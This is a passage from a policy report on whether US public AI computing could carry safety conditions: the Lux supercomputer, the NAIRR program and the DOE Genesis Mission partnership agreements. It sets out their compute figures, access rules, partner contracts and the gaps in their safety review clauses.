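This limits what a safety condition on Lux could cover. Epoch AI projects from current trends that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 calculations by the start of 2027. Their developers would have little reason to train them on Lux, so a rule that applied only to models trained there would miss nearly all of them. To reach frontier models, the condition would have to cover a company's other work too, as the NIH Guidelines do for universities. A frontier developer seems unlikely to accept that in return for time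 on Lux, since the entire machine would add only 0.7 percent to the capacity of Colossus 2.

A company may still want more computing than it can get. Microsoft's late deliveries show that companies cannot always get capacity on time, even when they can pay for it. Meta has told investors that Muse, its new AI product, takes a lot of computing to run. But a company short of hundreds of thousands of chips gains little from 4,000, especially when it has to share them.

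### Why a small share can still matter

The value of public computing depends on what a user could get without it. Suppose scientists want to train a model that needs 10^24 calculations, one five-hundredth of Grok 4's total. All of Lux could do this in about two days at 30 percent efficiency, and a tenth of the machine could do it in less than three weeks. A university group with eight chips as fast as Lux's would need about two and a half years.

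The ratio of about 1 to 1,550 is therefore a poor measure of the government's influence over universities. Universities do not depend less on public computing when Amazon builds another data center, and they may depend on it more if the leading developers take up more of the chips that others could have rented.

Start-ups are in between. The smallest block of time OLCF sells on Lux is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 320 chips continuously or 3,200 chips for 18 days. At 30 percent efficiency, that is about 7.6 × 10^24 calculations, or one sixty-sixth of Grok 4's total. OLCF claims that no other system offers chips on this scale without a long-term commitment, but it is selling the time, so the claim needs checking against commercial offers. A start-up that needs thousands of chips for a few weeks could well find OLCF's offer attractive, though it could turn to a commercial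 cloud if the terms became too demanding.

The Genesis Mission's share of Lux shows the same difference in value. AMD names three projects with time on the machine. One uses AI agents to help design a fusion power plant, another builds models for materials and manufacturing, and the third forecasts river flow and water temperature for power plants in the Tennessee Valley. None of these needs nearly as much computing as Grok 4.

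Public computing time is scarce even for this group, however. TechRadar counts 297 projects in the program's first year. If they divided the Genesis half of Lux equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours, or five chips running all year. DOE will therefore have to choose among projects, and applicants competing for time have a reason to accept its terms. Before granting time, for example, DOE could reasonably ask them to assess whether a model could be misused.

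Such a condition could have some value for safety even though it would not affect frontier developers. A small model can be dangerous if its training data are dangerous enough. A research group might use a machine like Lux for a few days or weeks to train a small model on data about how pathogens spread. The government would then have influence over the developer at the point where the risk arises.

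## Could access to public research computing carry safety conditions?

The US government already attaches conditions to the AI computing it gives academics. Users of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) must share their results openly and report on their progress, but they don't have to test models for dangerous abilities or report accidents involving them. The National Science Foundation could add such duties, but they would mostly bind professors and students, because the companies that train frontier models take part in NAIRR mainly as donors.

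The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, after an executive order by President Biden set a 90-day deadline. NAIRR is a matching service with no supercomputer of its own. Universities, federal agencies and companies agree to share machines, models and data, and the program decides which applicants get them. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026), but NSF kept it going and is now making it permanent.

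### How a request works

Applicants must work for an eligible organization in the United States, although most resources are open to foreign citizens. The *NAIRR Program* page from ALCF, Argonne's main supercomputing center, lists universities, non-profit organizations, federal agencies and their research centers, state, local and tribal agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Companies generally need a grant, according to *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026), but academics do not. Anyone may use the open datasets and models without applying.

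Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, sets out the process for everything else:

1. The project leader submits a proposal of up to three pages, which covers the scientific goal, the computing needed, any help the team wants and its experience.
2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal in a roughly monthly cycle.
3. A committee with a representative from every supplier matches the successful proposals to resources. It may reduce the amount or pick a different machine. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies.
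4. The applicant hears within three months, and the supplier takes another one to three weeks to set up access.
5. The team has up to 12 months to use the resource, and it sends in progress reports.

Researchers who only want to try out a machine can apply for a smaller, three-month allocation and get an answer within two weeks.

Reviewers use six criteria: fit with the program's focus areas, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the resource, the team's experience and a justified estimate of the computing required. None of them covers whether someone could misuse the result. Deems tells applicants that reviewers do not review their funded research a second time. That makes sense for projects a federal agency has already examined, but NAIRR also accepts unfunded projects, some of which may never have had an outside review of their risks.

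Safety was a research topic in the NAIRR Pilot. The pilot's first call for proposals, in early 2024, gave preference to work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI," such as testing AI systems or making them harder to attack. By May 2024, AI safety research was one of several focus areas, alongside cancer treatment and the power grid. The current list includes interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), security and trust, but safety is no longer listed by name. Such a preference gets more safety research done without requiring anything of other projects.

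### Who supplies the machines and models

Most of the government-funded computing comes from university supercomputing centers that NSF supports. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists machines with 1,360 H100-generation chips at five centers, as well as older chips. Those 1,360 chips are about a thousandth of the number of H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, and the centers also use the machines for other work.

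NSF names 13 other federal agencies as partners. DOE offered time on Summit, an older Oak Ridge supercomputer, and on experimental AI machines. NASA and the Department of Agriculture supply data. NIH and DOE lead a separate branch, NAIRR Secure, for research on sensitive data such as medical records.

Several agencies and companies also provide safety tools that users can choose to use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contributes expertise in testing and risk management, and the Defense Department offers a "responsible AI toolkit." IBM provides datasets for evaluating safety, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers a platform for testing AI systems. If NSF wanted to require some testing, it would not have to build a program from scratch.

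The largest company contributions are $30 million in support from NVIDIA, including $24 million of computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Four frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also contribute. Some donors set their own conditions. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and Anthropic offered 10 researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. Microsoft later offered up to $3.5 million in credits for work on drugs, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025).

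This arrangement weakens NSF's ability to influence frontier developers through NAIRR. The companies receive goodwill and contact with researchers, which they could easily do without, while NSF relies on them for the most capable models. Dahan's slides list the cloud computing offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause," without giving a reason. If NSF made donors promise to test their commercial models before release, a donor that disliked the condition could stop giving.

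### The operations center

On September 1, 2026, NSF announced an operations center to run the permanent program. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is worth $35 million over five years and that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years.

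The award provides $7 million a year for staff and services. The center will coordinate the suppliers, build a single national application portal, train users and take over suitable functions from the pilot. The suppliers will still provide the computing, which the center's budget is not meant to buy. An applicant's access to a large machine in 2028 will therefore depend on what NSF, other agencies and companies choose to provide.

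The change is a convenient time for NSF to add a safety condition, because the center is redesigning the process that every applicant goes through. Under the pilot, a program office of federal officials writes the policies on allocations and awards, while working groups run the services. Officials like these would probably write any new question on the application form, and the center would add it to the portal.

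### What users sign

ACCESS is an NSF program that shares supercomputers among researchers in every field, and most of its machines also serve NAIRR. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) is therefore a good guide to what their operators expect. Users accept it when they create an account and again every 12 months. Its main terms are as follows.

| Obligation in the ACCESS policy | Main purpose |
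|---|---|
| Protect passwords and report suspected breaches immediately | Security |
| Keep anyone under a federal research-security ban off the project | Security |
| Do not upload proposals to unapproved generative AI tools | Confidentiality |
| Obey the law, including export controls and medical privacy rules | Legal compliance |
| Use the machine only for the approved project | Control over public resources |
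| Do open research intended for publication, and do not use the machine for financial gain | Public benefit |

None of these is a safety condition, although two come close. Export controls and other laws could stop some dangerous work, and the rule about approved projects prevents a team given computing time to study crop diseases from using it to design malicious software. The second rule works only if the proposal describes the risky part of the project, and the NAIRR application has no question about that.

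Individual suppliers add their own rules, which are mostly about using the machines properly. TACC's *User Policies*, for example, require that any data a user stores belong to an approved project, and users who ignore this may lose access. AI companies' terms are closer to safety conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban the use of their models to help make biological weapons, and Meta's Llama licenses contain similar bans. A NAIRR user may therefore find stricter safety terms in a company's usage policy than in the rules for a public supercomputer. However, those terms cover only the use of that company's model, so they do not apply to a new model that a professor trains from scratch.

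Reporting requirements are light. The first call required updates of about two paragraphs after one and three months, then a three-page final report. The current terms still require short progress reports and a final report. NAIRR also publishes the project leader's name, the abstract and the resources awarded, so outsiders can see roughly what each team is doing. None of this would show whether a finished model could give dangerous advice.

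### The task force's plan and the NAIRR bill

The pilot's rules are less extensive than the ones its designers proposed. Congress ordered a task force of government, university and industry experts to plan the resource. The task force's January 2023 final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, recommended $2.6 billion in funding over six years, including about $2.25 billion for computing, data and other services.

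The task force wanted the organization running NAIRR to work with an ethics advisory board on criteria for evaluating research proposals and the resources on offer. The criteria would cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Users would also have to take regular training in their rights and responsibilities. For sensitive data, the report recommended the "Five Safes" framework, which covers the safety of the project, people, setting, data and outputs. "Safe" here mainly means that nobody can use the research to identify the people in the data.

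A training requirement and a review board would still have been conditions of access. They could later have covered misuse of models, because the people and procedures would already have been in place. The pilot adopted the task force's management structure, but its published criteria do not include an ethics review of each proposal.

Congress has not yet made NAIRR permanent by law. MeriTalk reported in September 2026 that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill earlier that year to do so. The original version, the CREATE AI Act of 2023, would have required NAIRR's operator to set requirements on privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and trustworthiness, to review applications against them and to audit research done with its resources.

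If the new bill keeps this clause, it would put safety review in statute, so that a change of program office could not quietly end it, and it would provide for audits. The operations center's award does neither. The operator would still decide what "safety" required, which could be anything from a misuse test before release to a checkbox on a form.

### Stanford's experiment

Stanford University has tried something close to a safety condition on research support. Its Ethics and Society Review began with a grant program for AI research, and applicants could not receive their money until they had completed the review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals, in *Ethics and Society Review*.

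Each applicant first wrote a statement describing how the research might harm society or particular groups, and committed to ways of reducing those harms. A panel of Stanford faculty from different disciplines read the statement and could go back and forth with the researchers until it was satisfied. The panel looked at harm to people outside the study, whereas an ordinary research ethics committee mostly protects the participants. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve affected people in planning the research, misuse of the results (known as dual use) and unrepresentative data.

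All 26 researchers who responded to the survey said they would be willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few respondents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 37 to 77 percent. People who depend on a funder may also be reluctant to criticize its requirements.

The study did not compare these projects with similar ones that skipped the review, so it does not establish whether the changes made the research safer. It does show that a university can withhold research money until applicants have thought about harm, and that most applicants will tolerate this. NAIRR could do the same with computing time. Finding reviewers would be harder, since Stanford needed a panel for one grant program at one university and NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects.

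### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's version of NAIRR, the AI Research Resource, includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In November 2023 the British government promised its new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access to the resource. Much like the NAIRR pilot's first call, this favors safety researchers but doesn't require other users to test their models. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, does expect the organizations it funds to vet foreign partners before working with them, which is a security condition.

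Start-ups and small companies can train models at the EU's AI Factories, which are centers built around publicly funded supercomputers. Applicants generally have to be based in an EU country or in one that takes part in the relevant EU programs, so an American company without a European establishment would be refused whatever its safety record. The EU's main safety duties are in its general AI law, the AI Act, which applies to developers wherever they get their computing.

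Under that law, a company that puts a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the EU market must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 calculations. A start-up therefore cannot escape these duties by leaving an AI Factory for a private cloud. But the Act exempts models that exist only for scientific research, and it places much lighter duties on models below the threshold. An access condition could still be useful for these models, as it could in the United States.

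### How much force a NAIRR condition would have

University researchers depend on public computing, but a safety condition that applied only to NAIRR would be easy to avoid. ACCESS also accepts AI projects, offers many of the same machines and, according to Deems, approves 83 percent of its projects in about one business day. NAIRR requests take six to eight weeks. An applicant who disliked the NAIRR condition could apply to ACCESS instead and perhaps use the same computer. To prevent this, NSF would have to put the condition in both programs.

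Safety conditions on this access would cover much less than the NIH Guidelines do. A NAIRR allocation is for one project for up to a year, and a professor who receives one can still do anything lawful on a privately rented machine.

The projects are also small by industry standards. Michael and Middelkoop's example of an excellent proposal asks for 50,000 GPU-hours. Even on H100 chips running at 30 percent of their 8-bit peak, those hours would supply about 10^23 calculations, less than a nine-hundredth of the threshold in California's law. A NAIRR condition, like a condition on Lux, would miss nearly all frontier models.

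Compliance checks would be weaker than at a biology laboratory, where a local committee reviews experiments and a safety officer can inspect the lab in person. NAIRR's reviewers read a proposal before the work starts and receive short reports afterward. The operators can see who is using the machine and for how long, but they cannot tell from a usage log what a model has learned. The bill's audit clause would help if Congress passed it, although the auditors would need to know how to test models.

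The penalty is better suited to the task. Under the ACCESS policy, the project's leader, the operators and the organizations that grant access can suspend or end a user's access. Losing a supercomputer account halfway through a thesis is a serious problem for a doctoral student and the supervisor. But the penalty falls on the user or the project and doesn't put the university's other allocations at risk, so its administrators have less reason to police the work than they do under the NIH rules.

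### Whether a condition would be worth it

The best argument for a safety condition on NAIRR concerns open release. Research products must be openly available, and one of the program's focus areas is creating open-source models. Once a team publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so the release can't be undone. If the team trained the model on data about dangerous viruses, the openness rule would push it toward a release that a safety rule ought to prevent. The first call provided another route for teams that expected to produce commercial inventions, but none for teams whose results might be dangerous to publish. NSF could fix this at almost no cost by adding an exception.

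Some NAIRR projects also reach many people without training a model. Michael and Middelkoop also describe a request for $16,000 of credits for an OpenAI model to answer queries on a website with about a million users a month. If the system gave bad medical advice, for example, the size of its audience would matter much more than the number of calculations behind it.

Safety conditions could also train students, though this benefit would come more slowly. Some students who learn to build models on NAIRR will later work for frontier developers. Those who have had to write down how a model could be misused, and then test for it, may be more likely to expect the same at a company. Biology offers some support for this, since biosafety review is now a normal part of biologists' work, but there is no direct evidence that a university requirement changes how AI companies behave years later.

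The objection is that the paperwork would fall on the people who pose the least risk. Most NAIRR projects involve work like analyzing medical images or teaching undergraduates, for which a long safety questionnaire would be a waste of time. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, notes that members of research ethics committees are often unpaid and may lack the time or training to assess an application properly. Researchers often think these committees check compliance but do little to make research safer. A NAIRR panel with the same problems would delay harmless projects and might still miss a dangerous one.

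Much of this objection disappears if the condition depends on the risk. The application could ask whether the project will use data on dangerous pathogens or toxins, whether it will train a model to attack computer systems, and whether the team plans to release a powerful model's weights. Most applicants would answer no to all three and continue with the application. The few who answered yes would agree to test for misuse before release, using tools that NIST and others already supply, and to report any serious incident. NSF could check a sample of the "no" answers, as the new federal policy on gain-of-function research does.

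## What do AI companies and the national laboratories exchange, and on what terms?

AI companies give the national laboratories chips, models, cloud credits and sometimes money. In return they get access to data, scientists and instruments, or a building with enough electricity for their computers. Most of the terms protect government property or settle who owns the results. But the model agreements that DOE published in July 2026 include a safety condition that requires some Genesis Mission partners to test an AI model before releasing it if the model could help someone make a weapon. This requirement is tied to the joint project, so it does not cover nearly all of what a frontier developer builds on its own.

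### Five kinds of agreement

DOE and its laboratories mainly use five kinds of agreement with companies. The table starts with the one that binds least.

| Agreement | What it can require | Who owns the results | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | Very little, since it only states what the two sides hope to do | A later agreement decides | Each side covers its own costs |
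| User facility agreement | Following the facility's rules and doing only the approved project | Usually the user, with a license for the government | DOE if the user publishes the results, the user if they stay private |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | A share of the joint work from each side | Each side owns what its own staff invent, and the company can negotiate a license to the laboratory's inventions | Both sides, but the laboratory can't give the company money |
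| Strategic partnership project | Paying the laboratory and following its site and security rules | Usually the company | The company |
| Co-investment | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Depends on the deal | Both sides |

A user facility is a publicly owned machine or instrument that outside researchers can apply to use, such as the Frontier supercomputer. A laboratory could easily add a safety term to the agreement that every user must sign to get an account. The term would cover only the work done on that machine, though, and a condition on the National AI Research Resource would have the same weakness.

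A CRADA suits a company that wants to work with a laboratory's scientists rather than just use its equipment. Federal law lets the partners keep the results confidential for up to five years. They write a joint work plan, which could include a safety test.

In a strategic partnership project, which DOE used to call "work for others," the laboratory sells its research to a customer. A company might pay the laboratory's nuclear engineers to check a reactor design, for example. Although the laboratory is the supplier, it could have leverage to impose safety conditions on its customer, because DOE doesn't allow its laboratories to compete with private firms for this work. In principle, a customer that refuses the laboratory's terms has no American company to turn to.

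In a co-investment, the company and the laboratory each contribute to a machine and divide the time on it. These arrangements have no standard form. Neither side can easily withdraw once the chips are installed.

According to ExecutiveGov, the Genesis Mission's contracting models include CRADAs, strategic partnership projects, a consortium, and an intermediary that brings in smaller firms.

### The first year of the Genesis Mission

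President Trump signed the order launching the mission on November 24, 2025, and DOE announced MOUs with 24 organizations on December 18. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists four frontier developers among them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD also signed, but Meta is not on the list. The signatories had either answered a DOE request for information or already had related projects with the department, and neither route depended on how safely a company develops its models.

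The MOUs commit the companies to little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information and discussing "potential follow-on agreements" for specific projects. Any safety duty would have to be set out in a later agreement.

OpenAI was working with the laboratories before it signed. It had put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories could use them. It had also held an event with the laboratories where more than 1,000 scientists at nine sites tried frontier models on problems from their own fields. The scientists got early experience with the models, and OpenAI got expert testing and structured feedback that it could use to develop later systems.

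In February 2026 DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to match companies with laboratories and funding opportunities. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) names four working groups, on AI model building and validation, data standards, computing infrastructure, and robotics. Validation could include checks for dangerous abilities, but no group has safety in its title. RTI International, the non-profit that manages the consortium for DOE, expects members to carry out the groups' ideas under future project agreements, so the binding terms, as with the MOUs, come later.

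Companies soon pledged a lot more than their signatures:

- In July 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members. They included computing, cloud credits, access to models, scientific expertise and some direct funding.
- By October 8, 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. NVIDIA pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed.
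- By late November, the total was $2.5 billion and the consortium had about 70 members, FedScoop reported.

These totals are hard to compare with a federal budget. A credit for using a model costs its developer much less than the list price if the developer has spare capacity, and the announcements give no delivery period. The pledges still matter to DOE, which would otherwise have to find money for the same services.

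### The funding call

The Department of Energy (DOE) also pays companies to take part. In *The Genesis Mission* (2026), it offers $293.76 million to teams working on problems such as nuclear fusion, critical minerals and biotechnology, in awards of $500,000 to $16 million. Wilkinson reports that small teams could apply without a company, but large teams had to include one. In the first 278 projects, companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profit organizations. DOE later awarded $159 million to 12 large teams, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), an average of about $13 million each.

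Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that a for-profit member must cover at least 20 percent of the cost of research and development, and 50 percent for demonstrations and commercial applications.

The Department of Energy (DOE) makes these awards through "other transactions" rather than grants or ordinary federal contracts. Congress created this form of agreement so that agencies could work with organizations that usually avoid government money. DOE's *Guide to Other Transactions* (2023) explains that most of the rules for federal contracts and grants don't apply to it. DOE can therefore ask for unusual terms. For instance, Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) warns companies that DOE can claim significant rights over new inventions. DOE could also ask for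 safety tests, but a company can bargain to remove them because regulations fix few of the terms.

A $13 million project can justify a lot of paperwork for a start-up, but OpenAI's pledge to the consortium is more than 12 times the largest award that DOE offers. The funding call therefore gives DOE influence over small companies and university teams, but almost none over the developers giving it credits.

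### What the order requires of partners

Section 5(c) of the order is about outside partners. It tells the Secretary of Energy to protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit," then gives four instructions:

1. The Secretary must develop standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing. These could carry terms of any kind, including safety terms.
2. The Secretary must set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and the sale of inventions. These are intellectual property terms.
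3. The Secretary must set strict rules on data access and cybersecurity, and require partners to comply with classification, privacy and export control laws. These are mainly security terms.
4. The Secretary must establish procedures for vetting users and collaborators, which is also a security measure.

None of the four requires anyone to test a partner's model for dangerous abilities. The phrase "maximize public benefit" and the instruction on model-sharing agreements are both broad enough to justify such a test, if DOE chooses to read them that way.

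The order's reporting rules leave a similar gap. The Secretary must report to the President every year on matters such as the platform's capabilities, the number of students involved, scientific results and the outcomes of partnerships. The Federal Register text doesn't list accidents or misuse as required topics. An official could mention a dangerous model under "outcomes," but the order wouldn't require anyone to look for one.

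### What the model agreements add

Later documents from the Department of Energy (DOE) go further than the order. DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains templates for the funding call, including a funding agreement between DOE and the team that wins an award, and a Data Use Agreement between a national laboratory and its partner. The table sorts their main terms by purpose.

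| Document | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Funding agreement | Keep out companies that countries such as China and Russia own or control, and disclose key staff's foreign ties | Security |
| Funding agreement | Do the work in the United States and report export control violations immediately | Security |
| Funding agreement | Report inventions and confirm the right to use all data and software | Intellectual property |
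| Funding agreement | Optional: show that the model is interpretable, controllable and hard to attack, and design it to reduce misuse | Safety and security |
| Data Use Agreement | Divide ownership of the model and its weights | Intellectual property |
| Data Use Agreement | Limit access to sensitive data and promptly report security incidents to the other partner | Security |
| Data Use Agreement | Write a risk plan that follows NIST's framework | Safety |
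| Data Use Agreement | Publish a "model card" with each released model, listing its known risks and recommended safeguards | Safety |
| Data Use Agreement | Test models that could enable serious harm before release or outside use | Safety |
| Data Use Agreement | Keep logs good enough for a safety audit | Safety |

The funding agreement is mostly about security. DOE can review the foreign ties of the people running a project at any time. If it finds a serious risk that the team can't reduce, it may withhold a payment, take back one it has already made, or end the award, and the team can't appeal the finding. The only terms on model behavior are in a milestone for building the model, in square brackets as text for DOE and the team to adapt. If the final agreement omits the bracketed text, that milestone would not require the team to show that people can control its model. The omission would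 be notable because the agreement's stated purpose includes developing "self-improving AI models."

The agreement's list of incidents reflects the same priorities. A team must tell DOE as soon as possible about a death, an injury that puts someone in hospital, a serious environmental violation or more than $50,000 of damage to government equipment. The list has no entry for dangerous behavior by an AI system, which would be reportable only if it qualified as another kind of incident, such as a failure of a hazard control system or an incident likely to attract media attention.

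The Data Use Agreement contains the clearest safety condition that DOE has attached to the mission. Its "Safety Review" clause requires the partners to review a model or dataset before releasing it if it could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They must carry out red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to get harmful results from the model, and a safety assessment based on the relevant NIST standard. Another clause allows them to restrict access to a high-risk model or not release it publicly. If they release it, they must add safeguards in proportion to the risk.

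Suppose a start-up and a laboratory build a model that predicts how mutations change a virus. Under the templates, the project would go roughly as follows:

1. The team signs the funding agreement with DOE.
2. Within 30 days, the start-up and the laboratory sign their own agreement, and DOE gets a copy before paying for the first milestone.
3. They prepare the virus data and record where it came from and how they may use it.
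4. They train the model and keep logs, so that an auditor could reproduce the result.
5. Before release, they find that the model might help someone make a virus more contagious. They bring in testers and assess the danger.
6. They decide to let only approved researchers use the model.

Under the template, the main safety check comes at the end, when the partners have already spent the money and may be eager to publish. In a biology laboratory, a university committee would review the work before it started. The risk plan might catch a problem sooner, but the template doesn't give an outside body the power to approve or reject the plan.

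### Where the safety review stops

The clause leaves the partners to decide whether a model "could enable harmful capabilities," and a partner that wants a quick release has a reason to decide that it couldn't. The laboratory's involvement helps because its scientists may know more about weapons than the company does, but as a partner, the laboratory also wants the project to succeed. DOE could have an independent body audit a sample of these decisions, as the federal policy on gain-of-function research does.

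The review may also miss models that the partners intend to publish openly. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) sets the rules that the laboratory, a particle physics center near Chicago, must follow for this funding call. Open research projects use an open version of the "Bridge Agreement," the contract that links a team to the laboratory under CRADA law. Other projects must use a different version together with a Data Use Agreement. The Safety Review clause is in the Data Use Agreement, so it does not automatically apply to open projects. Mistakes in open projects are the hardest to correct, because nobody can recall a published model.

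DOE could close this gap by putting the clause in the open version too. The same rules now apply beyond Fermilab, since Brookhaven National Laboratory (2026) has a clause with the same title in its contract. DOE could make the change when it revises or replaces the funding call for a second competition, planned for fiscal 2027.

The review covers only a small part of a company's work. If Google helped a laboratory build a model of new battery materials, the agreement would not cover Google's Gemini models. Fermilab's clause applies to work under this one funding call and not to "any other aspect of prime contract performance." The NIH Guidelines, by contrast, also cover an institution's privately funded work.

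The template is less clear about whether the safety review covers a company's existing model when a project uses it. It defines an "AI artifact" to include models that the partners use or create, and the Safety Review clause refers to "models or datasets." A laboratory could therefore argue that a commercial model used in the project needs a review before its next outside release. A frontier developer would almost certainly reject that reading, since it would give a project partner a say over its main product. If DOE wants the review to cover such models, it will have to say so explicitly.

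The penalty for skipping the review is uncertain as well. The template requires partners to comply with its safety clauses before they distribute or sell what the project produces. If a company ignores this, the laboratory could object, and DOE might treat the breach as a reason to end the award. But in one of the template's options, the company receives an "irrevocable" license to deploy the model in the United States, so the laboratory might struggle to stop a company that broke the rule after the project ended. By contrast, Fermilab's clause on foreign access immediately voids any transfer of rights that breaks it.

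Either side can end the funding agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so a company that no longer likes the terms can leave by giving up the remaining funding.

The templates are a starting point for negotiation, so the terms of an individual project may be stricter or weaker. DOE encourages teams to use the templates but does not always require it. It posted a revised set on July 20.

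DOE has also published voluntary safety advice. In October 2026 it released Genesis Agent Skills, a free set of instructions that researchers can load into AI coding tools. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that they cover AI safety, the monitoring of AI agents and data management. A researcher who asks a coding assistant with these skills to check a program for safety problems would get an answer based on DOE's guidance. This could help a team that lacks a safety specialist, but only if someone asks for the check. DOE could make the package more useful by requiring teams to run the safety checks before they receive their final payment. This would require little new work because the tools already exist.

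### The deals for Lux and Solstice

The Lux supercomputer, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory leases, is the clearest example of co-investment. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, told GovCIO Media (*Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*, 2026) that the laboratory operates Lux and supplies the data, space, power and cooling. AMD, which makes the chips, shares the cost and in return gets half of the machine's time. The other half goes to Genesis projects.

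Each side's half is about 1.75 million node-hours a year. AMD gets a working machine without finding a site or a power supply, and it can show future customers what its chips do in a national laboratory. The government gets new AI computing without buying a supercomputer outright.

The split makes a safety condition harder to apply evenly. On the Genesis half, DOE chooses the projects and can attach terms to each award. On the other half, AMD has paid for the right to use the time or pass it on to customers. The smallest block on sale, 175,000 node-hours, is a tenth of that half. If the terms deterred a buyer, AMD would bear much of the loss, so it has a reason to keep them lenient.

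Because Oak Ridge runs the whole machine, it could require every user to accept the same safety terms, just as they all follow the same password rules. But it would have had to settle this with AMD before signing, when AMD still wanted something from it. The next opportunity may be Discovery, the larger machine that Oak Ridge and AMD plan for 2028.

The terms for Solstice, the much larger machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory, are less clear. NVIDIA is helping Argonne build it, along with a second computer called Equinox. Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president, told the same outlet that Argonne would get the technology that major AI laboratories use and that it would be "there for all of the scientists." His description doesn't cover who pays or whether companies would get a share of the computing time.

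How Solstice is shared matters because of its size. If Argonne and its partners divided it as Oak Ridge and AMD divided Lux, the companies' half would have about 125,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 times as many as all of Lux. On the assumptions used for Lux (8-bit numbers and 30 percent of peak speed), that half could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about 11 weeks, or about 22 weeks with 16-bit numbers. A safety condition on Solstice might therefore cover a few frontier models, unlike one on Lux, because a company short of chips could use Solstice to train such a model. The partners can add this condition most easily before they agree on how to share the machine.

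### DOE's reasons and the objections

Energy Secretary Chris Wright argues that the government is no longer the right body to design or build the biggest computers. He wants companies and laboratories to combine their strengths and move quickly. At a conference in May 2026, he described the new partnerships as ones "where we don't go through a long process" and the two sides instead make a deal that works for both.

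Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, gave a simpler reason when he told FedScoop in November that partnerships are important because the mission is "limited by funding." The companies have pledged $2.5 billion, more than five times what the Senate's draft bill would provide for the mission in fiscal 2027.

The partnership model has brought in a lot of resources within a year, but it hasn't always been fast. Lux was already late in May 2026, when Oak Ridge expected it to be running by July, and it opened in November. That may still be faster than an ordinary government purchase, but one late machine isn't enough evidence to tell.

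Some critics object that Genesis takes money from other research. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If the reports are right, a physicist whose project has nothing to do with AI could lose funding to an AI project. More of DOE's research would also come under the mission's terms, so gaps in the mission's safety rules would matter more.

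Wright's preference for quick deals raises another difficulty, because a slow process often gives an agency time to add conditions and outsiders a chance to object. NIH, for example, gave the public until October to comment on its draft biosafety policy. When an official and a company settle a deal privately, one of them has to bring up safety, and neither gains much by doing so. Standard terms like those in the Data Use Agreement partly solve this, because the official can start from a text that already includes safety conditions.

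### Who depends on whom

In the consortium, DOE receives support from the companies, whereas universities needed NIH's money. DOE's scientists get chips, models and credits that Congress has not paid for, and the companies could reduce that support if they disliked a new condition. DOE has therefore given up some of a funder's usual influence.

But DOE does not depend equally on every donor. NVIDIA and AMD account for $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion that companies had pledged by October, or more than 60 percent. They mainly sell chips, so a rule on testing frontier models would hardly affect them. OpenAI's $200 million is about 8 percent of the total. If DOE made model testing a condition for frontier developers to join the consortium, and OpenAI left in protest, the mission would keep most of its pledged support.

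Losing OpenAI's models would still hurt DOE, because scientists want the best models and OpenAI makes some of them. But the consortium includes Anthropic and Google, which offer alternatives. DOE also requires anything the MOU partners produce for the mission to work on more than one company's chips, to keep its hardware options open. If DOE imposed the same condition on all the developers at once, though, they could refuse together, and DOE would have no obvious substitute.

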